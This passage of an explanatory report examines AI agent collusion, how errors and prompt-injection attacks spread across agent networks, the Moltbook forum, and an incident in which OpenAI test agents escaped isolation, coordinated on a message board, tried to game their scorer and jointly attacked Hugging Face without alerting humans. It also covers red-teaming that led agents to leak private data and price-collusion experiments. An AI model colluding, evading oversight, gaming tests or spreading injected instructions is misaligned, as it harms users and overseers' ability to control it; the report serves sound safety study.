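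Rival goals alone would not prevent such a deal. Suppose two AIs each get nothing they want if people stay in control, but each has an even chance of getting everything it wants if they join forces. Both would prefer to join forces unless one of them minds the other's success as much as it values its own. *a common sense case for mutually misaligned agis allying* discusses this possibility in a world where people hope to play many AIs of similar ability off against each other.

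The premise about code is harder to assess. A short program is easy to predict, but a language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. A partner could also show false code, the same problem that Dai's AIs would face. Copies of one model have an easier way to predict each other, since each can go by what it would do itself. Yudkowsky says that verifying such commitments is beyond human-level intelligence, so experiments with today's agents can neither refute nor support the argument.

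Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, reached the opposite conclusion in a 2019 report and defended it in 2022. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts the report and adds comments from 2025. Drexler argues that people could safely use superintelligent systems without trusting any one of them by dividing the work. Some systems would compete to propose plans, others would look for faults, and people would choose among the plans. He argues that collusion becomes harder when there are many systems with different histories and goals, when they can communicate only through limited channels, when each decision stands alone, and when a single defector can make the collusion fail.

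The last condition can make a large difference. If each of 20 critics would stay silent about a deceptive plan 90% of the time, and they decide independently, the chance that all stay silent is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. But if the critics are copies of one model that all react alike, the chance is still 90%. Drexler's case therefore depends heavily on how different the systems are.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these conditions in markets where agents could not send messages. Most of the agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents were instructed to care about long-run profit, and short-sighted agents about immediate profit.

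| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |
| One language model, one simpler program still learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

This is good evidence for Drexler on numbers, at least beyond three sellers, and on differences in patience and information. A difference in model size didn't help, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues cite evidence from a real market that also suggests diversity matters. In a study of German petrol stations, pricing software raised margins only if all the local competitors adopted it. The results from the metals market are more mixed. Groups of sellers that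 mixed GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet traded at slightly lower prices than groups that used only GPT-4.1, but earned at least as much in total.

*Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) objects that human cartels are fragile for reasons that don't apply to AI. Managers forget, lose their tempers and can't follow thousands of prices at once, whereas AI agents can spot cheating in milliseconds and punish it without fail. Faster detection would help a cartel, by the same reasoning as the delay formula. But the claim that AI agents commit perfectly doesn't fit agents like Sol and Opus 5, which could have kept their word but didn't. An agent that can punish cheating may also not want to, and a capable agent may be just as good at finding ways to cheat that its partners will miss.

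*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) is closer to Drexler's view, and proposes adapting measures already used against human cartels. One is leniency, which spares the first cartel member to confess. Leniency rewards betrayal, so it should work on agents that break deals for a cent. It would do little against Yudkowsky's AIs, which would make deals only with partners they expected to refuse leniency.

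Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply about one-off decisions. Drexler recommends giving each system one problem at a time with no memory of earlier ones, which removes the repeated dealings that hold an ordinary cartel together. The AIs Yudkowsky describes could collude without such dealings. For present agents, the evidence favours Drexler, but his proposal is for systems that people have deliberately arranged to make collusion difficult. Trading agents on the open internet, by contrast, deal with each other repeatedly, can often see each other's prices, may run on the same few models, and can use A2A to write to agents their owners have never heard of. Drexler lists all of these among the conditions that make collusion easier.

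## Does a common language let errors and attacks spread?

An error can spread through a group of agents even if all of them are honest, whereas collusion requires at least two that expect to gain from it. Suppose a supplier's website wrongly says that a manufacturer has recalled its bottled water. A shop's agent reads this, cancels its order and tells other shops' agents about the recall, and they cancel their orders too. If the page also asks readers to alert everyone they trade with, some agents may do so, even though their owners never asked them to. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) traces several kinds of attack to agents' lack of a reliable way to separate information from instructions. The virus in *Snow Crash* exploits a similar weakness in people.

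### When a message spreads

Suppose each agent that adopts a message sends it to *k* others. A share *s* of them can understand it, and each of those adopts it with probability *p*. Each adopter then produces an average of *R* = *k* × *s* × *p* new adopters. The message spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The table uses *k* = 10 and *p* = 0.15.

| Share that can understand | *R* | Average new adopters in the tenth round, starting from one |
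|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 58 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 6 |
| 67% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.006 |

At an *R* of 0.6, a message reaches only 2.5 agents on average, including the first. Using different languages could therefore keep a message from spreading widely without stopping all communication. But language models translate well, and if they can understand 95% of messages in other languages, *s* is at least 0.95 and *R* is back above 1.4. A common protocol can also raise *k*, because it lets agents contact others that nobody had connected them to.

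The formula has no term for recovery, but *AgentWorm* (2026) adds one in a projection for a network where every agent has five contacts per cycle. If operators clean up 5% of the affected agents each cycle, the projection's equivalent of *R* is between 21 and 32. By the same equations, cleaning up half of them each cycle would lower it to between 1.6 and 2.4, which is still high enough for the attack to persist. The projection assumes that all agents are equally well connected, which is rarely true in practice.

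*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) shows how uneven spread can be. It simulated groups of 30 personal assistants linked only by the files their users shared. Assistants affected early on passed harmful text to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. But 53% of all affected assistants passed it to nobody, while the 20% that spread it most caused 69% of the transmissions. The three that spread it furthest were each the most widely read assistant in their group. The average *R* is therefore a poor guide to what will happen after one particular assistant adopts a message. *R* also falls as fewer unaffected agents remain.

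### Errors in a chain

The formula also treats the message as fixed, although agents often rewrite what they pass on. Hammond and colleagues tested the effect of this on 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote the article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new version. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step. A reader comparing two neighbouring versions might notice little wrong. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, asking for humour encourages changes, and the score doesn't separate missing facts from false ones.

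Newer models lose details too. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent a short news story about library renovations along chains of 100 agents running on Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent had instructions to share the important parts with the next. On average, about 9 of the story's 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The agents mostly deleted details rather than replacing them, which is roughly what the instructions asked for. The city's name always survived, but hedges and quotations tended to disappear within a few steps, so a councilman's warning that costs were "likely to increase" could become a statement that they would increase. People who read texts from the ends of such chains found them more credible than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

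Agents can also damage a document they are supposed to preserve. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents and then reverse the edits, ten times. A perfect model would have ended with the original. After these 20 steps, the best models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had corrupted 25% of the content on average. The average for all 19 was 50%, although 17 of them preserved Python code almost perfectly. Only one model worked on each document, but every step ran in a fresh session, which resembles passing the document between agents with no shared history.

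None of these chains had to cross a language barrier, so a common language doesn't keep facts intact. Translation adds errors of its own. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate texts back and forth, and small changes in wording and fact built up. Keeping agents' languages different may therefore be a poor defence against errors, since messages still get through, with translation errors added.

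Passing text on can also remove mistakes. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains on topics from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. In chains of three agents, a score for false or unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, with small losses in factual consistency and quality. One likely reason for the difference is that these models could compare claims with their existing knowledge. The agents in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains had no information with which to check how an invented city council had voted. Agents that pass on yesterday's stock levels or a new delivery date can't check those details against existing knowledge either.

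### When agents agree because they copied

Repetition can make an error more convincing. Suppose a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If three independent sources agree, the chance that they are right is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 80%. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) warns that agents may take such agreement as evidence that a claim is correct. They may also store the claim and reuse it, as *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. If they publish it, other agents can find it through search, a route that *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) examines.

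In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent held only part of the evidence. Honest agents could work out the facts by talking, but a single deceiver with a key piece of evidence often stopped them. Some honest agents kept repeating the falsehood after the deceiver had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less likely to settle on the false answer, but left it uncertain rather than correct.

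### Microsoft's live network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes researchers' attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a particular person and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer activated the agents every few minutes to post in a forum, send direct messages, trade goods and vote on each other's posts. They had been interacting for weeks. The platform had some safeguards, including a 30-minute wait between posts and restrictions on agents with poor reputations.

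The researchers sent one agent a message that asked it to disclose private data and pass the request on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and all complied. It circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits, and used over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for. Each agent forwarded it to only one other, so *R* was about 1 and the number of copies in circulation did not grow.

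In another test, the researchers got one agent to post a false claim about a second agent, and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the original poster. Some agents invented supporting details. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

The researchers also set up three fake accounts that vouched for each other, and many agents accepted this as confirmation and gave away information. A few refused, and one said "a chorus is not a credential". In a fourth test, an agent rewrote the attacker's request in its own friendlier words before passing it on, which removed any sign of where it came from.

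These case studies come from one platform and don't include success rates, so they show that an attack can pass between agents that serve different people, but not how often it would. Newer models may also resist better. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, although its previous models were highly vulnerable to an automated attacker it had trained. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, harmful text still reached 60% to 80% of the assistants in the larger groups when they ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Developing that text took 4,002 trial runs. The researchers stopped testing xAI's Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, so they don't know whether it would have resisted a longer attempt.

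The chance of success is unlikely to reach zero, since OpenAI accepts that attacks through text may never disappear completely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. Even a very small chance can still be too large in a big network. If an affected agent can reach 1,000 others and all of them understand it, a *p* of 0.2% gives an *R* of 2. OpenAI also recommends limiting what agents can do, assuming that somebody will mislead them. Such limits reduce the harm from each successful attack even if they don't change *R*.

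### Where two protocols meet

An attack can reach an agent through a tool it uses over MCP and move on to other agents over A2A. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formally modeled the rules of MCP, A2A and three other protocols. A program then searched each model for a short sequence of operations that would break a security requirement. When the researchers paired the protocols in eight ways, 30 of the 43 cross-protocol requirements they checked failed, including 7 of 9 for MCP with A2A.

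In a typical case, text that arrives through one connection leads the agent to use a permission it holds through another. Each step is valid by itself, and no protocol makes anyone responsible for how the steps combine. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a related gap, in which an action that needs the user's consent under one protocol goes through another that has no consent step. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) attributes some of the risk to protocols' differing assumptions about whom to trust. Delegation makes the problem harder to resolve. Lotfi and Karim note that an agent receiving a task through A2A knows only its immediate caller, not who first asked for the work.

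The figure of 30 out of 43 depends on requirements that Zheng and colleagues drew up themselves, some of which go beyond anything the protocols promise. They tested only two of the eight pairings on real software, and they used versions of MCP and A2A that have since been replaced. Even with these limits, the results complicate the case for keeping several protocols, because each connection between two protocols must be secured. A single standard would not solve the problem either, since chaining one MCP server to another broke 5 of 7 requirements and connecting two A2A systems broke 2 of 4.

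### Warnings spread too

Corrections use the same channels as errors. Suppose a correction persuades 20% of the agents that understand it, and the original mistake persuades 15%. If each agent has ten contacts and they all share a language, the correction's *R* is 2, so it spreads faster than the mistake. If only four of those ten contacts understand the agent, the correction's *R* is 0.8 and it dies out as well. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) also argues, without numbers, that dense networks spread errors quickly, while sparse ones make it harder for the group to correct them.

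A few of Microsoft's agents began to post warnings about suspicious messages, although nobody had specifically told them to. One wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but agents may struggle to tell a good warning from a bad one. The false claim that drew 299 comments was also a warning about suspicious behaviour.

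Incompatible formats may only delay an attacker, who can translate a message or write it several ways. In the earlier example, it takes about 17 rounds for 1,000 agents to adopt the message in a single round when *s* is 100%, and about 38 when *s* is 80%. The extra time could be very useful, but only to operators who notice the attack and have a fix ready. A flaw in a common format may expose everyone who uses it, but its maintainers can write one patch instead of a separate patch for each private format.

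### Different languages and different models

A language barrier lowers *s*, while a mix of models can lower *p*, because a message that works on one model may fail on another. Suppose five models are equally common, and a message persuades agents on one of them 15% of the time and agents on the other four 3% of the time. The average *p* is then 5.4%, so with ten contacts *R* is only 0.54, even if every agent understands every message.

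*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives some support to this idea, because it developed the harmful text separately for each model. But every group it tested ran on a single model, so it did not measure how much mixing models would help. An attacker could also prepare a different text for each model. Mixing models can have a drawback too, since mixed teams did worse on joint tasks in the survival game that Tessera and colleagues built.

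Variety among agents may be hard to achieve. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models because building a leading model costs so much. Those models are also trained on overlapping data, and sometimes on each other's output, so agents from different companies may share more flaws than one would expect.

Agents that share a flaw can fail together without exchanging messages. If a model misreads the dates on a certain kind of invoice, every shop that uses it may pay on the wrong day. *R* is zero in this case because nothing passes from one agent to another, so giving each shop's agent a private language would not prevent the mistaken payments.

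## What have large groups of agents done when they could talk freely?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave a few agents a task and a way to communicate, then measured the result. In 2026 they could also study two much larger groups that nobody had set up as an experiment. On the social network Moltbook, agents could talk freely but did very little together. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a common message board and worked on joint projects for days. Both groups had a common language, so language alone can't explain why one worked together so much more than the other.

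### Two million agents on a forum

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a close copy of Reddit, with topical forums, comments and votes. A person registers an agent by pointing it to a file of instructions on the site. The agent then runs at intervals, usually of four hours or more, to check the feed and decide whether to post or comment. More than two million agents had registered by mid-February. Agents debated whether they were conscious, wrote manifestos against humanity and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Screenshots of these posts circulated worldwide.

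In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether the agents influenced each other by comparing the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterward. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than the earlier ones, and the result was much the same for posts picked at random from the same day. Votes made no measurable difference either, since an agent's later posts were as close to its unpopular earlier posts as to its popular ones.

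The three researchers also looked for leaders. Each day a handful of agents attracted far more attention than the rest, but the handful changed from day to day. When the researchers posted questions about which members were influential, the agents didn't agree on an answer and often made up their references.

These averages compare the general meaning of posts, so they could miss an agent that picked up a single fact or name (some coined names did spread on Moltbook). Earlier work summarised in *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents shifted towards the kind of content that got upvotes, so the agents may have influenced each other a little, but far less than the volume of posts would suggest.

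*Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) analysed 3.5 million comments from the first three weeks. Only 5% answered another comment, and 65% shared no distinctive vocabulary with the post above them. By the fifteenth comment under a post, only about a third of a comment's words were new to the thread. Half of all posts in Brach and colleagues' data got a first comment within about 34 seconds. Agents were more likely to share words with what they answered when replying to another comment, where 27% of replies had no content words in common with it, compared with 56% of comments written directly under a post.

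The forums also didn't develop strong norms of their own. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook forums with Reddit forums on the same subjects over two weeks. The most active 1% of agents wrote 47.7% of the text, against 13.5% for the most active 1% of Reddit users. A third of the agents posted in more than one of the five forums, while hardly any Reddit users did, so the same few agents appeared across the forums and made them look alike. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the five Moltbook forums were a large part of a new site, while their Reddit counterparts were a tiny part of Reddit. Two weeks is also a short time for a community to form norms.

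### Agents or their owners?

All of this assumes that the agents wrote the posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) recounts that security researchers found the site's database open to anyone and its 1.5 million agents at the time belonging to about 17,000 human accounts. Journalists then found that a person could post directly as any agent.

Ning Li tried to use the timing of posts to tell agents acting on their own from agents prompted by people. An agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person should post less regularly. The score is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts, divided by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 6 minutes, 6 minutes, 12 minutes and 15.6 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1.5. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Ning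 Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. Ning Li also traced six viral themes, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

A 44-hour shutdown provided a check, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the accounts that posted within six hours of the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which fits the idea that irregular accounts had attentive owners. But an owner who reconnects an agent quickly isn't necessarily writing its posts, and signs of human involvement in the text, such as promotional language, did not match the timing. The 15.3% figure is therefore rough.

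Even when an agent's timing is perfectly regular, its owner has still configured how it behaves. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which people set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a programmable persona. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), which draws on interviews with Moltbook users, one user's agent said, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine." The user had also configured the agent that gave this answer. An agent with fixed instructions about its interests has little room to be influenced by anyone, so Moltbook may be better evidence of what owners allowed than of what agents can learn from each other.

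### A board that nobody planned

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the second case. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each with its own task, many of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. Some agents got around their isolation, about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and many tried to tamper with the test or the records of their own work.

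The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same service and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, which the investigators sorted by type.

| Type | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
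| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

About 25,000 of the messages, roughly a third, were for a particular agent. On Moltbook, only one comment in twenty answered another, though the two measures aren't identical.

### Who did what

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The new agent decided there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began giving other agents assignments. It sent hundreds, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents passed parts of their work on to others, and when the investigators picked 30 agents at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the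 new agent.

No person had appointed this leader. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, making one agent the chief executive had not helped much. The difference may be that this leader emerged from the group, but the group also had a different task and mostly ran on a different model. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, in which participants specialised in what they called lanes. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside shut them down. Activity then fell sharply, but losing so many agents would have reduced it even if none of them had been coordinators.

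The agents also developed words for managing things they shared. HOLD asked others to leave something alone, VETO blocked a plan that another agent had announced, and "owner" marked who was responsible. These words could work well. In one case, the owner of a file that a team depended on stopped responding, and the file disappeared. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to the file. It looked up how long an agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it.

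Another agent asked the board for consent or a veto before emailing an outside researcher to request access to data. A second agent, a leading participant in the attack on Hugging Face, objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first dropped the plan. Agents could evidently use the board to restrain each other as well as to spread the attack, but they seldom used it for restraint. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes one of the few agents that refused, which called the attack "clearly unethical". The investigators found only three to six agents that even considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

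### Conflicts on the board

The rules often failed. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. Anyone could post under any name, and one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another and setting off an action. After this, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents had published keys by 13 July, and they sent 429 signed messages. At least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

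Agents also pressured each other to take risks for the group. Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk failing its own task, so the coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part. When one agent that had promised to take part tried to delay its test by two hours, another told it that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would help hundreds, and added "please honor commit". The first agent appears to have gone through with the test.

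### What the group could do that one agent couldn't

Wijk and colleagues judge that agents using the board reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some of the reasons have little to do with effort. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't use anything that happens afterwards. On the board, agents about to finish arranged for information about the scoring to reach those still working. In another case, an agent volunteered for a test that might end its run and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others had posted warnings not to repeat the test, whereas a lone agent could have learned of the danger only by being lost itself.

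But the group also shared a large mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out the answers to their tasks by a method the test did not allow. They then concluded from a published paper about the test that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained answer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer did not do this, and the agents could have submitted the answers they had. After they reached this conclusion, the agents spent most of their work on the board, including the attack, trying to get around the supposed check. Twelve hundred agents discussed the scorer for days without anyone correcting the mistake, presumably because none of them had better information.

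The same belief seems to have drawn more agents into the attack than instructions from other agents did. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or gain access to it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The categories overlap, and an AI model sorted the agents without a careful check, but the gap is wide.

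### Reading it afterwards

People could partly read the messages. Most were clipped English with underscores between the words, and simple pattern-matching could sort about 93% of the entries by type. Understanding them took much more context. For instance, an agent was "poisoned" if it had already seen its answer through a forbidden route. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified and looked inside far fewer.

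The main difficulty was the amount of material, which forced Wijk and colleagues to leave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that took some time to catch. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. The reading also came late. According to *Deviant Machines*, OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, twelve days after the board began.

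The investigation had other limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI redacted some details to protect its intellectual property and let them quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so much of the published reasoning is paraphrased. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query, and their remit did not include how training had produced the behaviour. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. However, they estimate that their records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

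### What differed

| | Moltbook | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Common language | Yes | Yes |
| Goal | Whatever each owner chose | Passing the same test |
| Models | A mixture | One model for about 95% of agents |
| Memory | Each agent's own files | Notes on the board that later agents used |
| Coordinator | None that lasted | Several |
| Benefit of sharing | Upvotes, with little apparent effect | One discovery could help hundreds of agents |

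The last row looks the most important, because it gives an agent a reason to read what others write. On Moltbook an agent lost nothing by ignoring the other agents. A third case also supports this. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They were looking things up on the web for a test and used the wiki to share answers. The researchers who found the posts think this was a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more such sites. But people are more likely to notice boards where agents cooperated, because agents that found a channel and ignored it would leave little to discover.

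People can also give agents a common goal. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) saw the Hugging Face incident as days of sustained, coordinated work, and wondered what similar agents would do with a problem worth solving. They gave groups of agents a scientific field and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major scientific errors in the part they had checked. They didn't compare the groups with agents that couldn't communicate, so it isn't clear how much working as a group helped.

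Shared memory probably mattered less for starting a board than for running one. OpenAI had rebuilt the service on 6 July after an outage, which erased an earlier board, and new agents set up another within two days. These agents may already have had the habit, however, because OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised boards during training since May. One researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) tried a crude version of this with other models. Agents rarely asked other agents for help, but did so far more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate.

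Moltbook shows that a common language and a place to use it are not enough to make a large group coordinate. The Hugging Face incident shows that a large group can coordinate through written messages without anybody directing it. It doesn't show that the group needed a common language, because there was no similar group without one. It also doesn't show how often such coordination would happen, because the 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those that OpenAI started. The Moltbook studies, by contrast, covered agents whether or not they had any interest in each other. The two cases differ in every row of the table except the first, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

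Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, recreated the first step of the incident with 70 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Half of the agents lacked a key they needed and had a note saying that another agent had received it by mistake. When a line in the agents' settings listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted a request for it, the first after 62 seconds. When the line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted anything, although the board was still running. The language, the model and the need for a key were the same in both versions, so the difference came from knowing about the board.

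Nobody answered the requests. Across all runs, none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, because they could finish their work without the board. On OpenAI's board, by contrast, the agents with something to offer were usually stuck themselves, so they had a reason to read it.

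## Would AI agents be safer if they were kept apart?

OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, and they attacked Hugging Face as a group only after some of them had found a way to talk to each other. There is a good case for isolating agents better, but doing so has drawbacks and is harder than it sounds.

### The case for isolation

Cutting a channel is one of the few safeguards that work even if the operator doesn't know what the agents want, whether they are honest, or what their messages mean. Agents that can't reach each other can't divide up the steps of an attack, recruit helpers, or agree on a price in writing. Cutting only some of the links can also help, because a harmful message dies out if each agent that adopts it passes it on to fewer than one other agent on average.

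Isolation also keeps failures local. Suppose ten pharmacies each use an agent to order medicines, and each agent has a 2% chance of making a serious mistake in a given year. If the agents are separate and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten make one in the same year is 0.02<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 100 quadrillion. If one agent's mistake always spreads to the other nine, the chance is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. Real links are looser, but errors do travel along them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a small error in the instructions of a group's first agent. In groups arranged as a chain, the error passed from one agent to the next. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argued in a 2025 essay that unexpected behaviour may be containable in a few agents but much harder to contain across many interacting systems.

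Separate agents are also easier to test. If twenty kinds of agent never interact, twenty sets of tests cover them. If any two may interact, there are also 190 pairs to test, and if any group may form, there are more than a million combinations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues conclude that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system. As SIPRI pointed out, no framework required or enabled AI companies to test their agents against each other's. Such tests would matter much less if the agents never interacted.

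Agents can do many jobs in isolation with little loss. Reid and colleagues describe agents that an operator has locked down, such as those that give customers standard answers or turn insurance claims into structured records. These agents have little need to consult others, and an operator can limit them to a few tools and narrow instructions.

### What agents lose by being apart

In a driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, models trained separately on American and Indian rules blocked emergency vehicles when they had to share a road.

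The researchers explain why two agents can pass every individual test and still fail together. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a developer can train an agent to play a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. But games in which the players want the same thing often have many good solutions that don't fit together. Suppose two cars are safe only if both pull over to the same side. An agent that always pulls right succeeds every time with a partner that does the same, but never with one that always pulls left. The most it can guarantee is a 50% success rate, by choosing at random.

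The two specialised models in the driving experiment could not announce their plans, so the experiment demonstrates the problem but doesn't test whether communication would solve it. Physical separation would also work, but it isn't possible for cars that share a road.

A similar clash can occur when companies develop their agents separately and connect them later. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations' agents may attach different meanings to the same field names, such as "deadline" or "authorised". For example, a supplier's agent might treat the deadline as the day the truck leaves, while the shop's agent treats it as the day the water arrives. Both would accept the order, as in the mix-up over cases and pallets. An attacker could also exploit the difference.

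Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations agree on definitions, test their agents together, and have both agents restate the terms before a deal becomes final, all of which requires contact. They explain how mismatched meanings cause failures but don't measure how often. They do cite a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification.

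### How errors grow in separate and connected groups

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent group. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, office work and programming. Each arrangement had the same tools and instructions and a similar total computing budget.

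In independent groups, the agents worked in parallel without contact, and a final step combined their answers. In centralised groups, a coordinating agent handed out the work and checked the results. In decentralised groups, the agents debated directly. Hybrid groups had a coordinator and some direct contact between agents.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Error factor | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
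| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent group | 37.0% | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised group | 47.7% | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised group | 46.3% | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid group | 45.2% | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The error factors are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' work. They don't mean that independent groups failed 17 times as often as single agents. Independent groups failed 63% of their tasks, about 1.2 times the single agents' rate of 53.4%. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other differences between the arrangements, the error factor by itself did not significantly predict performance.

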